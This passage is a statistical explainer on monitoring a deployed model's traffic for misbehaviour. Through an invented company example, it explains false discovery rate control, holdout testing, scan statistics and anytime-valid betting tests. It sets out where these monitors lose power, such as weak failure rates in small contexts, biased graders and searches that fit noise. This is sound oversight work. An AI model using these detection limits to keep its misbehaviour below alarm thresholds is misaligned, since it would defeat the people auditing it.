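Benjamini and Hochberg applied BH to a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. At the 5% level, only three differences met Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.0033. The difference in mortality missed it, with a p-value of 0.0095, the fourth smallest. BH's cutoff for the fourth smallest p-value is 4/15 × 0.05, or 0.013, so the difference in mortality counts as a discovery.

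They also proved that the procedure is equivalent to choosing the most lenient p-value cutoff for which

m × cutoff / number of alarms ≤ q

The top of this fraction is the number of false alarms to expect if every context is ordinary. In the invented example, the company can work through the possible thresholds using expected counts:

| Flags needed | 2% contexts found | 0.6% contexts found | False alarms | False share of all alarms |
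|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 28 | 64% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 21% |
| 5 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 6 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.3% |

With q set to 10%, BH requires five flags. It finds about ten of the 2% contexts and two of the 0.6% contexts, with about 0.3 false alarms.

The threshold depends on how many contexts have high flag counts. Five flags are enough for an alarm only if at least four contexts have five or more. If all 2,000 contexts were ordinary, this would almost never happen, so a context would need six flags to cause an alarm. Every alarm would also be false, so V / R would be 1 whenever there was an alarm, and the FDR would equal the family-wise error rate.

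BH also loses less power as the number of tests grows. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) reanalyzed a study of children exposed to low levels of lead, which measured 35 outcomes, divided into three groups. A method that controls the family-wise error rate found six harmful effects when applied to each group separately but only two when applied to all 35 outcomes together, while BH found nine either way. A company that divides its traffic by topic, product and output format could therefore lose much less power with BH than with Bonferroni.

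### Why whole-number counts make both rules stricter

The company allowed a false share of 10%, but the five-flag threshold gives about 3%. A four-flag threshold would give 21%, and there is no threshold in between. Bonferroni is also stricter than intended, with a 2.8% chance of any false alarm when 5% was allowed. Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that with independent tests and continuous data, the FDR of BH is exactly q times the share of ordinary contexts, which would be 9.9% here. With counts, the FDR can be lower than this but not higher.

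This extra strictness reduces power. Lowering the threshold from five flags to four would find about two more of the 0.6% contexts but also produce three more false alarms. A company that considers this worthwhile could set q to 25%, which would usually lead to a threshold of four. At 20%, the threshold would be four in about 40% of audits and five in the rest, depending on how many contexts reached four flags.

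In *The stable false discovery rate*, Ramdas (2026) studied how much such choices can change a list of discoveries. He ran BH at 10% on leukemia data with 7,129 gene measurements, varying the statistical test, the treatment of weak signals and the patients included. Across 120 versions of the analysis, the number of discoveries ranged from 178 to 951.

His remedy is to run several versions chosen in advance and give each finding a score between 0 and 1. Each run divides one unit equally among its discoveries, so a discovery gets a larger share when the run has fewer of them. The method averages these shares over the runs and, if every run has discoveries, rescales them so that the highest score is 1. If effort is then divided among the findings in proportion to their scores, the expected share spent on false ones equals the average FDR of the runs. In the leukemia data, 51.3% of the findings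 with scores above 0.75 were confirmed in a separate group of patients, compared with 5.5% of those with scores of 0.25 or less.

In the invented example, the company could run BH at 1%, 4% and 25%, which average 10%. These levels typically require six, five and four flags per context, respectively. Contexts with six or more flags would score 1, those with five about 0.6 and those with four about 0.25. Reviewers could briefly check the four-flag contexts instead of ignoring them.

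### When contexts overlap

The original proof for BH assumed independent tests. If each context is a different combination of language and topic, no conversation belongs to two contexts. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that tests in separate subgroups are independent if they pool no data. But a company may also test all Portuguese conversations, all tax questions and all answers in a particular format. These contexts overlap, so a burst of flags from one user asking tax questions in Portuguese would raise several counts at once.

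Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that BH still limits the FDR under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high count in one ordinary context must not make high counts in other contexts less likely. Contexts that share conversations will often meet this condition. Sharing a reference can also make tests dependent. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses BH to identify documents that were probably in a model's training data. All its p-values rely on the same calibration documents, and it cites the same result on positive dependence. Comparing contexts with one estimated background rate creates a similar dependence, because an estimate that is too low makes all of them look worse.

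For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a correction that replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

For 2,000 contexts the sum is about 8.2, so a limit of 10% becomes 1.2%. In the invented example, the company would need six flags, as with Bonferroni at 5%. The correction is probably too strict for most monitoring. The worst case for a closely related test comes from a kind of dependence that Benjamini and Yekutieli call "quite bizarre".

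Even when BH keeps the average share of false alarms low, overlap between contexts makes a single audit less predictable. One user's conversations could cause six false alarms in one audit after many audits with none. Overlap also inflates the number of true alarms. If ten problems each caused alarms in three overlapping contexts, there would be 30 true alarms, and a 10% limit would allow about three false alarms instead of one. Reviewers should therefore group alarms that share flagged conversations before counting the problems they have found.

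### How likely is one particular alarm to be false?

In a list with an overall false share of 3%, some alarms are more likely to be false than others. A context with ten flags is much more convincing than one with five. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, therefore distinguishes the FDR of a list from the local false discovery rate of a single result. The local rate is the probability that a context with exactly k flags is ordinary. For ten flags, the two-group prior used for shrinkage put this probability at 3%.

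BH uses the probability of *at least* k flags, so its rate is an average of the local rates of all the contexts on the list. The weakest alarms are more likely to be false than this average indicates. In the invented example, 63% of contexts with exactly four flags are ordinary, as are 18% of those with five and 2% of those with six. Efron uses a cutoff of 20%, which he admits is subjective, because much higher rates are likely to waste investigators' resources. By that standard, an alarm at five flags is only just worth investigating. In *Rejoinder* (2008), he supports using the FDR to choose the list and the local rate to show how certain each result on it is.

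A company can estimate a rough local rate directly from the data. Efron analyzed the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. In one narrow range of test results, he found 17 genes when 2.68 were expected by chance, so about 16% of them were probably false leads. A company could likewise count the contexts with exactly five flags and compare that count to the 0.3 expected by chance. But a typical audit would have only one or two such contexts, so the company would need a model that smooths the counts, such as the two-group mixture.

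A list can also miss most of the real differences. In the prostate data, BH at 10% reported 60 genes, but Efron estimated that over 400 differed between the two groups of men. Most of these had results so close to chance that reporting them would have meant including many ordinary genes. He expected a repeat of the study to produce a list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first. Similarly, BH finds about two of the ten 0.6% contexts in the invented example, and with another 500 conversations from each context it would probably find a different two.

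Prior knowledge can change a local rate considerably. Suppose the company judged in advance that one of the contexts had a 10% chance of being bad, instead of the usual 1%, because new training data covered it. If that context then had five flags, its local rate would be 2% instead of 18%, by Efron's formula for such cases. The company has to make this judgment before it sees the flags, because otherwise it could explain away any alarm it disliked.

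As with the two-group prior, the local rate depends on how much variation the company expects among ordinary contexts. Efron faced this problem when he compared the mathematics results of advantaged and disadvantaged students in 3,748 California high schools. The standard assumption about how results vary when there is no real difference was clearly wrong for these data, so he estimated the ordinary variation from the data instead.

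### Testing against a tolerance

Real contexts always differ a little, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the company in the invented example also tests all 500,000 of its English conversations as one context, and 0.12% of them are flagged. That is 600 flags, compared with 500 expected at the background rate, and the p-value is about 0.000008. A context with six flags in 500 conversations has twelve times the background flag rate but a higher p-value, 0.000014. If the company sorted its alarms by p-value, the small increase in English would rank above the twelvefold increase in the smaller context.

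In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) demonstrate this effect in an audit of simulated medical models. For each of 16 diseases, they tested for gaps in error rates by 15 patient characteristics, such as insurance and income, and used BH to account for the number of tests. The number of diseases in which a characteristic had a significant gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. Significance therefore depended partly on how much data each comparison had.

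The company can solve this by testing whether a rate exceeds a tolerance, the highest rate it is willing to accept. It calculates the p-value as if the true rate were equal to the tolerance, because that is the acceptable rate most likely to cause a false alarm. If the tolerance is 0.2%, the company would expect up to 1,000 flags in the English conversations, so 600 would not cause an alarm.

A tolerance makes small failures harder to find in small contexts. In 500 conversations, a rate of 0.2% gives one flag on average, so the p-value for five flags rises from 0.00017 to 0.0037. BH at 10% would then usually require seven flags. It would find about nine of the ten contexts with a 2% rate, but a context with a 0.6% rate would have about a 3% chance of causing an alarm. The company should therefore set the tolerance according to how much harm it can accept, and may want a lower one for dangerous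 medical advice than for flattery.

### What happened when researchers applied BH to subgroups

Two papers from 2026 combine BH with tolerance tests to find groups of people that a model treats differently. Both calculate p-values with empirical likelihood, which doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution, and both call the FDR the "false flagging rate".

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, simulated two groups with a tolerance of 0.05. Over 2,000 repetitions at each setting, the share of false alarms never exceeded 1.7%. Power rose from 56% when the groups' gaps were 0.075 and 0.225 to almost 100% when they were 0.25 and 0.75. A test with two groups is weak evidence for how the method would perform in an audit of thousands. The researchers also applied it to COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. With a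 tolerance of one percentage point, the method raised an alarm for African-American men under 25, whose high-risk scores were more often followed by reoffending than those of white defendants.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, ran a larger simulation, with 1,000 observations spread over 26 groups. They distinguish certification, which needs strong evidence before declaring a violation, from screening, which accepts more false alarms to catch problems early. They combined tests for each purpose with BH at 5%. These are the results for normally distributed data, where the tolerance was 0.25 and the violating groups exceeded it by another 0.25:

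| Test | Audits with a false alarm, no gaps | Audits with a false alarm, every group exactly at the tolerance | False share, half the groups in violation | Violations found, half the groups in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | 0% | 5% | 4% | 19% |
| Most sensitive screening test | 30% | 90% | 16% | 58% |

The screening test found three times as many violations, but BH no longer kept the false share below 5%. BH works only if its p-values are accurate, and the screening scores were not calibrated for this purpose. The paper presents the combination of BH and the screening test as an experiment and does not claim that it controls false alarms. A biased grader also makes p-values inaccurate, as in the crime fiction context from the invented example.

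The tolerance can also determine whether a violation is certified. In the COMPAS data, Tang, Xie and Zhu estimated with 90% confidence that high-risk scores were correct at least 2.51 percentage points more often for African-American defendants than for white ones. That is enough to certify a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three.

The proofs in both papers assume that the groups do not overlap, that the reference value is known in advance, and that no group's share of the data shrinks toward zero. They also describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. A context with 0.05% of the traffic and an expected 0.5 flags is far from that limit, so a company should use exact Poisson probabilities for small contexts instead of these large-sample methods. Still, the simulations are evidence that BH can work for subgroup audits when the individual tests are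 sound.

### What a limit on false alarms does not promise

The FDR is an average over many audits. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no procedure can guarantee a limit on the share of false alarms in every audit, because if all contexts are ordinary, even one alarm makes that share 100%. With BH at 10% in the invented example, about 71% of audits have no false alarms, 24% have one and 5% have two or more. A company that gets a single alarm cannot conclude that the alarm has a 90% chance of being real.

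The guarantee covers only the contexts that the company tests. Benjamini and Hochberg assume that these are known in advance, so any found by searching through the flags need separate treatment. A failure that no context captures, or that occurs only in contexts too small to test, does not affect the FDR.

The FDR also does not limit how many bad contexts the company misses. A system that never raised an alarm would have an FDR of zero. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can raise no alarms for at least three reasons: there is no problem, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the groups were too small. The report looks the same in all three cases. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compared how two clinical models perform in different groups of patients, calculated the sample size each group needed and found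 that only 57 of 156 groups had enough data. A company could do the same calculation for its contexts and list those where it found no problem separately from those with too little data to find one.

Finally, the FDR counts every context equally, so missing one where the model gives instructions for making a weapon counts no more than missing one where it mentions goblins too often. The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the harm. Roy and colleagues compare several medical uses and conclude that for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed cases matter most, because each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival. But they warn that too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore real alarms.

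One response is to weight the tests by severity. The company gives each context a weight, with the weights averaging 1, and divides each p-value by its context's weight before applying BH. In the invented example, suppose 100 of the 2,000 contexts involve severe harms and get a weight of 10, while the other 1,900 get about 0.53. The severe contexts typically need only four flags for an alarm, and the chance of finding a severe context with a 0.6% flag rate rises from 18% to 35%. The others still need five flags, because the p-value for five flags was far enough below the cutoff to stay below it after weighting. The expected number of false alarms rises by less than 0.2.

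The company has to set the weights before it sees the flags. It also has to choose which contexts get larger weights, since calling every context severe would return all the weights to 1. Weighting can't make up for a lack of data either. A severe context with a 0.6% flag rate would still go unnoticed about two times in three.

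## Testing contexts that were found by searching the data

The BH procedure requires the company to list the contexts before it looks at the flags. But it often finds contexts by searching the data. A reviewer may notice that several flagged conversations involve spreadsheets, or a slice discovery program may propose a group because its error rate is high. The company then uses the same flags to pick the context and to test it. An ordinary p-value is the probability that one context chosen in advance would have at least that many flags by chance. After a search, the company needs the probability that at least one of the contexts it could have picked would have that many.

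### Why a found context looks worse than it is

Suppose all 2,000 contexts in the invented example were ordinary. There would still be a 97% chance that at least one had four or more flags, and a 29% chance that at least one had five or more. The context with the most flags would therefore almost always have a measured rate of at least 0.8%, eight times its true rate, and a p-value of 0.0018 or lower if it were tested alone.

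The company can correct for 2,000 tests, but searches often cover far more. With 100 yes/no attributes, there are 161,700 ways to combine three of them. If each combination picked out 500 ordinary conversations, about two combinations would reach six flags, the Bonferroni threshold for 2,000 contexts, by chance. When a person reads flagged conversations and looks for something they have in common, the company doesn't know how many possibilities that person considered, so it doesn't know how many tests to correct for.

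Selection also makes real problems look worse than they are, which is known as the winner's curse. In the invented example, a context with a 0.6% rate averages three flags in 500 conversations and reaches the threshold of five only by chance. Those that reach it average 5.7 flags, a measured rate of 1.15%. The 2% contexts nearly always reach it, so their measured rate after selection averages only 2.04%. If the company changed the model after an alarm from a 0.6% context and then checked another 500 conversations, the measured rate would typically fall by almost half even if the change had done nothing.

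*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures the winner's curse on leaderboards that rank language models. For each of 14 benchmarks, the researchers randomly split the tasks in half 200 times, picked the top model on one half and scored it on the other. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the winner scored an average of 1.96 percentage points higher on the half used to pick it. The paper's statistical correction reduced this error to 0.18 points.

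### Separate data for finding and testing

The simplest remedy is to split the data into a discovery set, which the company can search freely, and a holdout set, which it uses only to test what the search found.

Suppose the company in the invented example searches half of the traffic, so each context has 250 conversations, and keeps every context with at least three flags. This leaves about 15 candidates: nine of the 2% contexts, two of the 0.6% contexts and four ordinary ones. In the other half, an ordinary context has a 0.2% chance of reaching three flags, which is low enough for a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests. On average, the company finds 7.7 of the ten 2% contexts and 0.4 of the ten 0.6% contexts, with less than a 1% chance of any false alarm. If it had fixed the contexts in advance and applied the Bonferroni rule to all the data, it would have found 9.3 and 0.8. Splitting the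 data halves the already small chance of finding a weak failure. In return, the company must correct only for the candidates it tests, however many other contexts it searched.

The split should keep each user's conversations in the same half. Otherwise one persistent user can produce many flags in both halves, and the pattern will seem to repeat. The holdout set can also be used only once. If a reviewer sees the results, changes the definition of a context to capture more flags and tests it again on the same holdout, the new definition has been fitted to the data used to test it.

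*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses such a split to compare two versions of a language model. For each context, another model reads some of the two versions' responses and proposes a description of how they differ. A grader then scores how well each held-out response fits that description, without knowing which version wrote it. The researchers test these scores and apply BH at 5% across all proposals.

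The number of candidates that pass a test on new data depends on the search method as well as the amount of data. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) looked for groups of people for whom a classifier ranks cases badly, then tested each group on separate data against 1,000 random groups with the same size and mix of outcomes. On US census data, a search for the largest performance gaps returned groups of about 25 people, and only one of the top five passed. When the search also favored large, balanced groups that were not just narrower versions of others, 99 of the top 100 passed. This second search found 41 groups in a dataset of only 690 credit applications, and none of them passed.

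### The JANUS procedure

*Measurement Under Selection* introduces JANUS, a procedure for checking where a language model's errors are concentrated. It has six steps:

1. The auditor fixes a list of descriptors, which are yes/no properties of the test examples, such as whether the input is long. Any errors that inspired a descriptor must come from other data.
2. The auditor splits the examples into discovery and holdout sets.
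3. On the discovery set, JANUS calculates each descriptor's lift: the error rate of examples with the property minus the error rate of those without it.
4. JANUS creates decoys by shuffling a descriptor's yes and no labels among the examples. The group sizes stay the same, but any link to the errors disappears, so the decoys' lifts show what chance can produce.
5. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false discoveries is at most 10%, and keeps every descriptor whose lift is at least that large in either direction.
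6. On the holdout set, JANUS recalculates the lift of each descriptor it kept. It confirms those whose lift has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points, provided that both groups contain enough examples.

The estimate in the fifth step is

estimated false share = (descriptors / decoys) × decoys that pass / descriptors that pass

For example, if there are ten descriptors and 200 decoys, and six descriptors and 12 decoys pass the threshold, the formula gives (10 / 200) × 12 / 6, or 10%.

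The researchers first tried JANUS on an audit with a known difficulty. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions that asked for a code hidden in linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed three. The model answered 102 correctly. Its error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the one-lookup questions. JANUS confirmed six of ten descriptors, but five of them involved the longer chains of lookups, so those five reflected the same problem. The sixth described questions where the needed rows were near the ends of the tables, which had a lower error rate.

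JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks: MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2. None of the seven descriptors for MuSiQue or the 41 for LongBench v2 passed the discovery step. SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates, still found groups on LongBench v2 with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall.

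In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, questions with many named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the others in the discovery set, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.008. In the holdout set, the gap was 5 points. The 36-point figure was probably a large exaggeration, though the true gap may not be zero.

### False reports and missed patterns

BH at 10%, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six descriptors as JANUS in the table-lookup audit and none on the public benchmarks. The two methods differed when there was nothing to find. The researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that every reported pattern was false:

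| Audit | BH: any false discovery | BH: any false confirmation | JANUS: any false discovery | JANUS: any false confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it had only 100 decoys for 41 descriptors. If all 141 lifts are due to chance, there is roughly a 29% chance that the largest belongs to a descriptor. When a descriptor does have the largest lift, no decoy matches it, so the estimated false share is zero and the descriptor passes. The measured rate was somewhat lower, at 23%, probably because descriptors overlap and lifts often tie in such a small sample. With 1,000 decoys, the chance of a false discovery fell to about 10% and the chance of a false confirmation to about 4%. BH doesn't have this problem here because the exact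 p-value for each descriptor is easy to calculate.

The lack of findings on the public benchmarks is weak evidence that the errors were evenly spread. In simulations with one real pattern, JANUS confirmed a difference of 5 percentage points at most 1% of the time and a difference of 15 points 4% to 10% of the time. For JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 36 or 37 points with the sample sizes of the table-lookup and MuSiQue audits, and 46 or 47 points with that of LongBench v2.

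These simulations were also easier than monitoring in one respect, because the property was present in half of the examples. JANUS would need changes before a company could use it on rare misbehavior. In the invented example, even a context with a 2% misbehavior rate is only 1.9 points worse than the rest of the traffic, so the ten-point minimum would reject every bad context. A minimum ratio to the background rate would make more sense.

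### Repeating the whole search on shuffled data

A holdout set uses up data that the search could have used. Permutation avoids this by measuring how impressive a result the search finds when there is nothing to find. The company shuffles the flags among the conversations, runs the entire search again and records the highest score. After many shuffles, the p-value for the best context in the real data is

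(1 + shuffles with a highest score at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 9,999 shuffles, a context that scores higher than every shuffled result has a p-value of 0.0001. *Measurement Under Selection* also tested this method, called max-T, with 499,999 shuffles, and max-T confirmed three descriptors in the table-lookup audit. BH confirmed six, but max-T controls the stricter family-wise error rate.

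Max-T is most useful when contexts overlap. If a company tests three nearly identical definitions of a context, Bonferroni corrects for three tests, while the highest score in the shuffled data hardly changes. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) applies similar reasoning to confidence bounds. It resamples the data, records the largest deviation across all subgroups each time, and uses those maxima to set the bounds. The bounds then hold for all the subgroups at once, so an auditor can choose which subgroups to report after seeing the results.

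Shuffling has to preserve harmless patterns in the flags. The company should shuffle whole users if one user's flags come in bursts, and shuffle within languages if the grader makes more mistakes in one language. Shuffling also spreads the flags from bad contexts over all traffic. In the invented example, this raises the average from 0.5 to 0.56 flags per context, so about 5% of shuffles contain a context with six or more flags, compared with 3% at the true background rate.

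The search must also be one the company can repeat exactly, such as a program it can run thousands of times on shuffled flags. A reviewer who noticed a pattern while reading cannot repeat that search, so the pattern must be tested on new or held-out data.

### Correcting as the search proceeds

Some searches don't have a fixed number of tests. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which starts with groups defined by one attribute and then adds attributes one at a time. It doesn't subdivide groups it has already found to be problematic, and it stops once it has found as many problematic groups as the user asked for.

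Because Bonferroni and BH need the total number of tests, Slice Finder uses alpha-investing. The search starts with a small budget for false alarms. Each test draws on this budget, and each discovery adds to it. The budget limits the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected total discoveries. Slice Finder tests large groups with few attributes first, since these are most likely to be real discoveries, and uses its entire available budget on each test. This makes early tests more powerful, but an early failure can leave little budget for later tests.

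The budget doesn't account for all of the selection, though. Slice Finder tests a group only if the difference in performance is already large in the same data, and groups below that minimum use none of the budget. A similar shortcut in the invented example would be to discard all contexts with fewer than three flags and apply Bonferroni to the remaining 44. The threshold would fall from six flags to five, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from 2.8% to 29%. The danger is smaller for large groups, which seldom show big differences by chance.

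### Scanning overlapping and nested contexts

A failure may affect Portuguese tax questions, all tax questions or all financial advice, and the company doesn't know which level to test. A scan statistic tests all the levels together. It scores every candidate context and compares the highest score with the highest from each simulated or shuffled dataset.

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, used this approach to find groups whose risk a classifier over- or underestimates. Their score compares how well two explanations fit the data: that the classifier's predictions are right, or that the true odds in the group are q times the predicted odds, with q chosen to fit best. For rare flags, the score for an unusually high rate is approximately

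c × ln(c / e) − (c − e)

where c is the number of flags in the group and e is the number expected. The score is zero if c is no larger than e.

A group in this bias scan can include any set of values for each attribute, such as three languages and two topics. Four attributes with five values each give almost a million groups, so the scan improves one attribute at a time instead of checking every group. It keeps the other attributes fixed, sorts the chosen attribute's values in an order guaranteed to reveal the best set, and repeats this until the score stops rising. The result may not be the best group overall, so *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), which uses the same kind of search, repeats it from random starting points. To get a p-value, Zhang and Neill simulated outcomes as if the classifier were right and reran the scan on each simulated dataset.

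They also planted errors in synthetic data and compared the scan with a regression that tested combinations of attributes. The regression did better when the errors were concentrated in one combination of two or three attributes. When the errors were spread across several related combinations, the scan detected them about 60% of the time and the regression about 25%.

In the COMPAS data, the scan found that the scores underestimated the risk of reoffending for people with more than five prior offenses. Their predicted rate was 60%, but 72% reoffended. After correcting for prior offenses, Zhang and Neill found another group, women charged with misdemeanors who had risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Their predicted rate was 38%, but 21% reoffended (p = 0.035). That odd list of scores suggests that the search partly fitted noise. In tests on several datasets, predictions for significant groups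 were biased in the same direction in held-out data, but by less.

### Kulldorff's tree-based scan

The tree-based scan limits the search to groups of related items. The statistician Martin Kulldorff introduced it in *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) to look for links between occupations and deaths from silicosis, a lung disease. In drug safety, the tree classifies diseases, with specific diagnoses as leaves and broader categories as branches. The scan scores every leaf and branch.

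Here is a small tree for the invented example, with three topics in four languages. Each leaf has 500 conversations and an expected 0.5 flags:

| Topic | Portuguese | Spanish | Polish | Thai | Topic total | Expected total | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5.09 |
| Cooking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Travel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

No leaf is unusual on its own. The leaves with two flags score 1.27, and about two thirds of trees simulated with only ordinary contexts have a leaf that scores at least that high. Polish travel questions score the same as Polish tax questions. The tax branch, however, has eight flags where two were expected, which gives it a score of 5.09. Only about 0.5% of the simulated trees have a score at least that high anywhere, whether in a leaf, a topic or the whole tree, so the branch's p-value is about 0.005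 after correcting for the search.

The excess is visible only because the tree groups contexts by topic. If the tree grouped them by language, the highest total would be the four flags in Polish, where 1.5 were expected, and ordinary traffic would produce a branch like that about a quarter of the time. A company could scan both a topic tree and a language tree, as long as each simulation also takes the maximum over both.

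*Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic* (Kulldorff, Dashevsky and colleagues, 2013) scanned the health records of three million people for side effects of antifungal and diabetes drugs across 732 overlapping disease groups. It found 24 significant groups, which fell into ten separate categories. Five of these were known side effects, and one deserved further study. The other four probably arose because people taking a drug already had a condition that made the disease more likely.

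*TreeScan* (Kulldorff, Shoaibi and colleagues, 2017) describes a scan for drugs that cause angioedema, a type of swelling. The scan raised 28 alerts, nine of them for drugs that doctors use to treat it. Correcting for the search does not remove this kind of error. A tree-based scan would also raise the false alarm about crime fiction in the invented example.

The scan also depends on good expected counts. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 44 studies, cites simulations in which small samples with background counts of zero could lead to too many false alarms. Most contexts in the invented example have no flags, so a company shouldn't calculate a context's expected count from its past flags alone. Shrinkage would give a more reliable figure.

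### Estimating how bad a selected context is

A valid test can show that a found context is worse than the background, but its measured rate is still too high on average. Selective inference corrects the estimate using the same data, by taking into account that the company would not have reported the context if it had fewer flags. With a five-flag threshold, the probability of k flags becomes

P(k flags, given at least five) = P(k) / P(5 or more)

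The adjusted estimate is the rate that makes the observed count most probable under this formula. In the invented example, the results are:

| Flags in 500 | Direct estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 0.75% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 1.16% |
| 10 | 2% | 1.96% |

The adjustment hardly changes the estimate for a context with ten flags, but it reduces the estimate for one with five to zero. When the true rate is very low, nearly all contexts that reach the threshold of five flags have exactly five, so a count of five fits a tiny rate best. The true rate may still be above zero, because a count right at the threshold is weak evidence of how bad the context is after adjusting for selection.

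Confidence intervals have the same problem. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, studied intervals for a group selected because it had the highest average. They proved that, for normally distributed data, an interval with exactly 95% coverage whenever a particular group is selected must have infinite expected width. Narrower intervals are possible if the 95% only has to hold on average across the groups that could be selected. In their example, a county superintendent looking for underperforming schools might accept such an average, but the staff of the selected school would want an interval that is reliable for their school. Hoff and Tokdar propose a compromise that uses data from the other groups, much as shrinkage does, and is approximately reliable over a range of plausible values.

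*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives intervals for the top group or the top few, and a list of groups that very probably includes the one with the highest true value. A company could use such a list to avoid assuming that its top-ranked context is the worst when several others might be. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the selection, so that a group near the cutoff could be either included or left out. This method selects groups almost as well as taking the highest scores, and its intervals are shorter than those of existing methods.

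## Checking the same contexts week after week

The invented example has so far covered a single audit, but a deployed model continues to be used. Suppose the company grades a million new conversations every week, again 500 from each of the 2,000 contexts. It then runs 2,000 × 52 = 104,000 tests a year.

With a threshold of three flags, those tests produce about 1,500 false alarms. The five-flag threshold, which the BH procedure typically chose when limiting the false share to 10%, produces about 18. Only about 3% of the alarms in a typical week are false, but the same bad contexts cause alarms repeatedly, while nearly every false alarm involves a new context. By the end of the year, the company has had alarms for all 20 bad contexts and about 18 ordinary ones, so almost half of the contexts on its list are there by chance.

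A Bonferroni correction for 104,000 tests raises the threshold to eight flags in a week. A context with a 2% flag rate still has a 78% chance of reaching that threshold each week, but one with a 0.6% rate has only a 1.2% chance, and more often than not it triggers no alarm all year. The company has to combine the weeks to see that this context produced about 156 flags over the year, where the background rate predicts 26.

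### Why an ordinary p-value fails

False alarms accumulate under the obvious way to combine weeks, which is to recalculate each context's p-value every Monday from all the data so far and raise an alarm when it falls below 0.05. An ordinary context has a 4.3% chance of a p-value that low in week 12, but about a 10% chance of at least one in the first 12 weeks, which means false alarms for about 200 ordinary contexts.

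An ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst fixed the amount of data in advance. Someone who looks every week and stops at the first low value is reporting the lowest of many p-values. If they keep looking, they will eventually get a low value even if nothing is wrong, which statisticians have called "sampling to a foregone conclusion" since the 1950s. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A monitoring team works this way by design, since it acts when the numbers look bad and keeps collecting data when they don't.

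### Testing a context with a bet

Anytime-valid tests allow an analyst to look as often as they like and stop for any reason. Ramdas and colleagues explain them through betting. Imagine that the company starts with $1 and bets each week that a context has a flag rate of 0.6%, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 0.1%. A week with k flags multiplies its money by the probability of k flags at the higher rate divided by the probability at the background rate:

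multiplier = P(k flags if 3 are expected) / P(k flags if 0.5 are expected) = e^(−2.5) × 6^k

If the context is ordinary, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so no strategy for when to stop can make money on average. Here is how the bet might go for one context:

| Week | Flags | Multiplier | Money after the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | $0.49 |
| 2 | 3 | 17.7 | $8.73 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.96 | $25.80 |
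| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | $2.12 |
| 5 | 4 | 106 | $225 |

The money at any point is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. If nothing is wrong, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money *ever* reaches a given amount, and for $20 that chance is at most 1 in 20. A company watching only this context could therefore raise an alarm in week 3 with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the context's whole lifetime. The loss in week 4 doesn't invalidate that alarm. Dividing 1 by the highest amount so far gives a p-value that stays valid however often the company checks.

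The guarantee holds only if the odds are fair. A grader that wrongly flags crime fiction would make this bet profitable even if the model behaves well, and so could a single user whose flags come in bursts.

For all 2,000 contexts together, a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm means waiting for $40,000. The price of being allowed to look every week is a higher threshold than a single test planned for a particular week would need:

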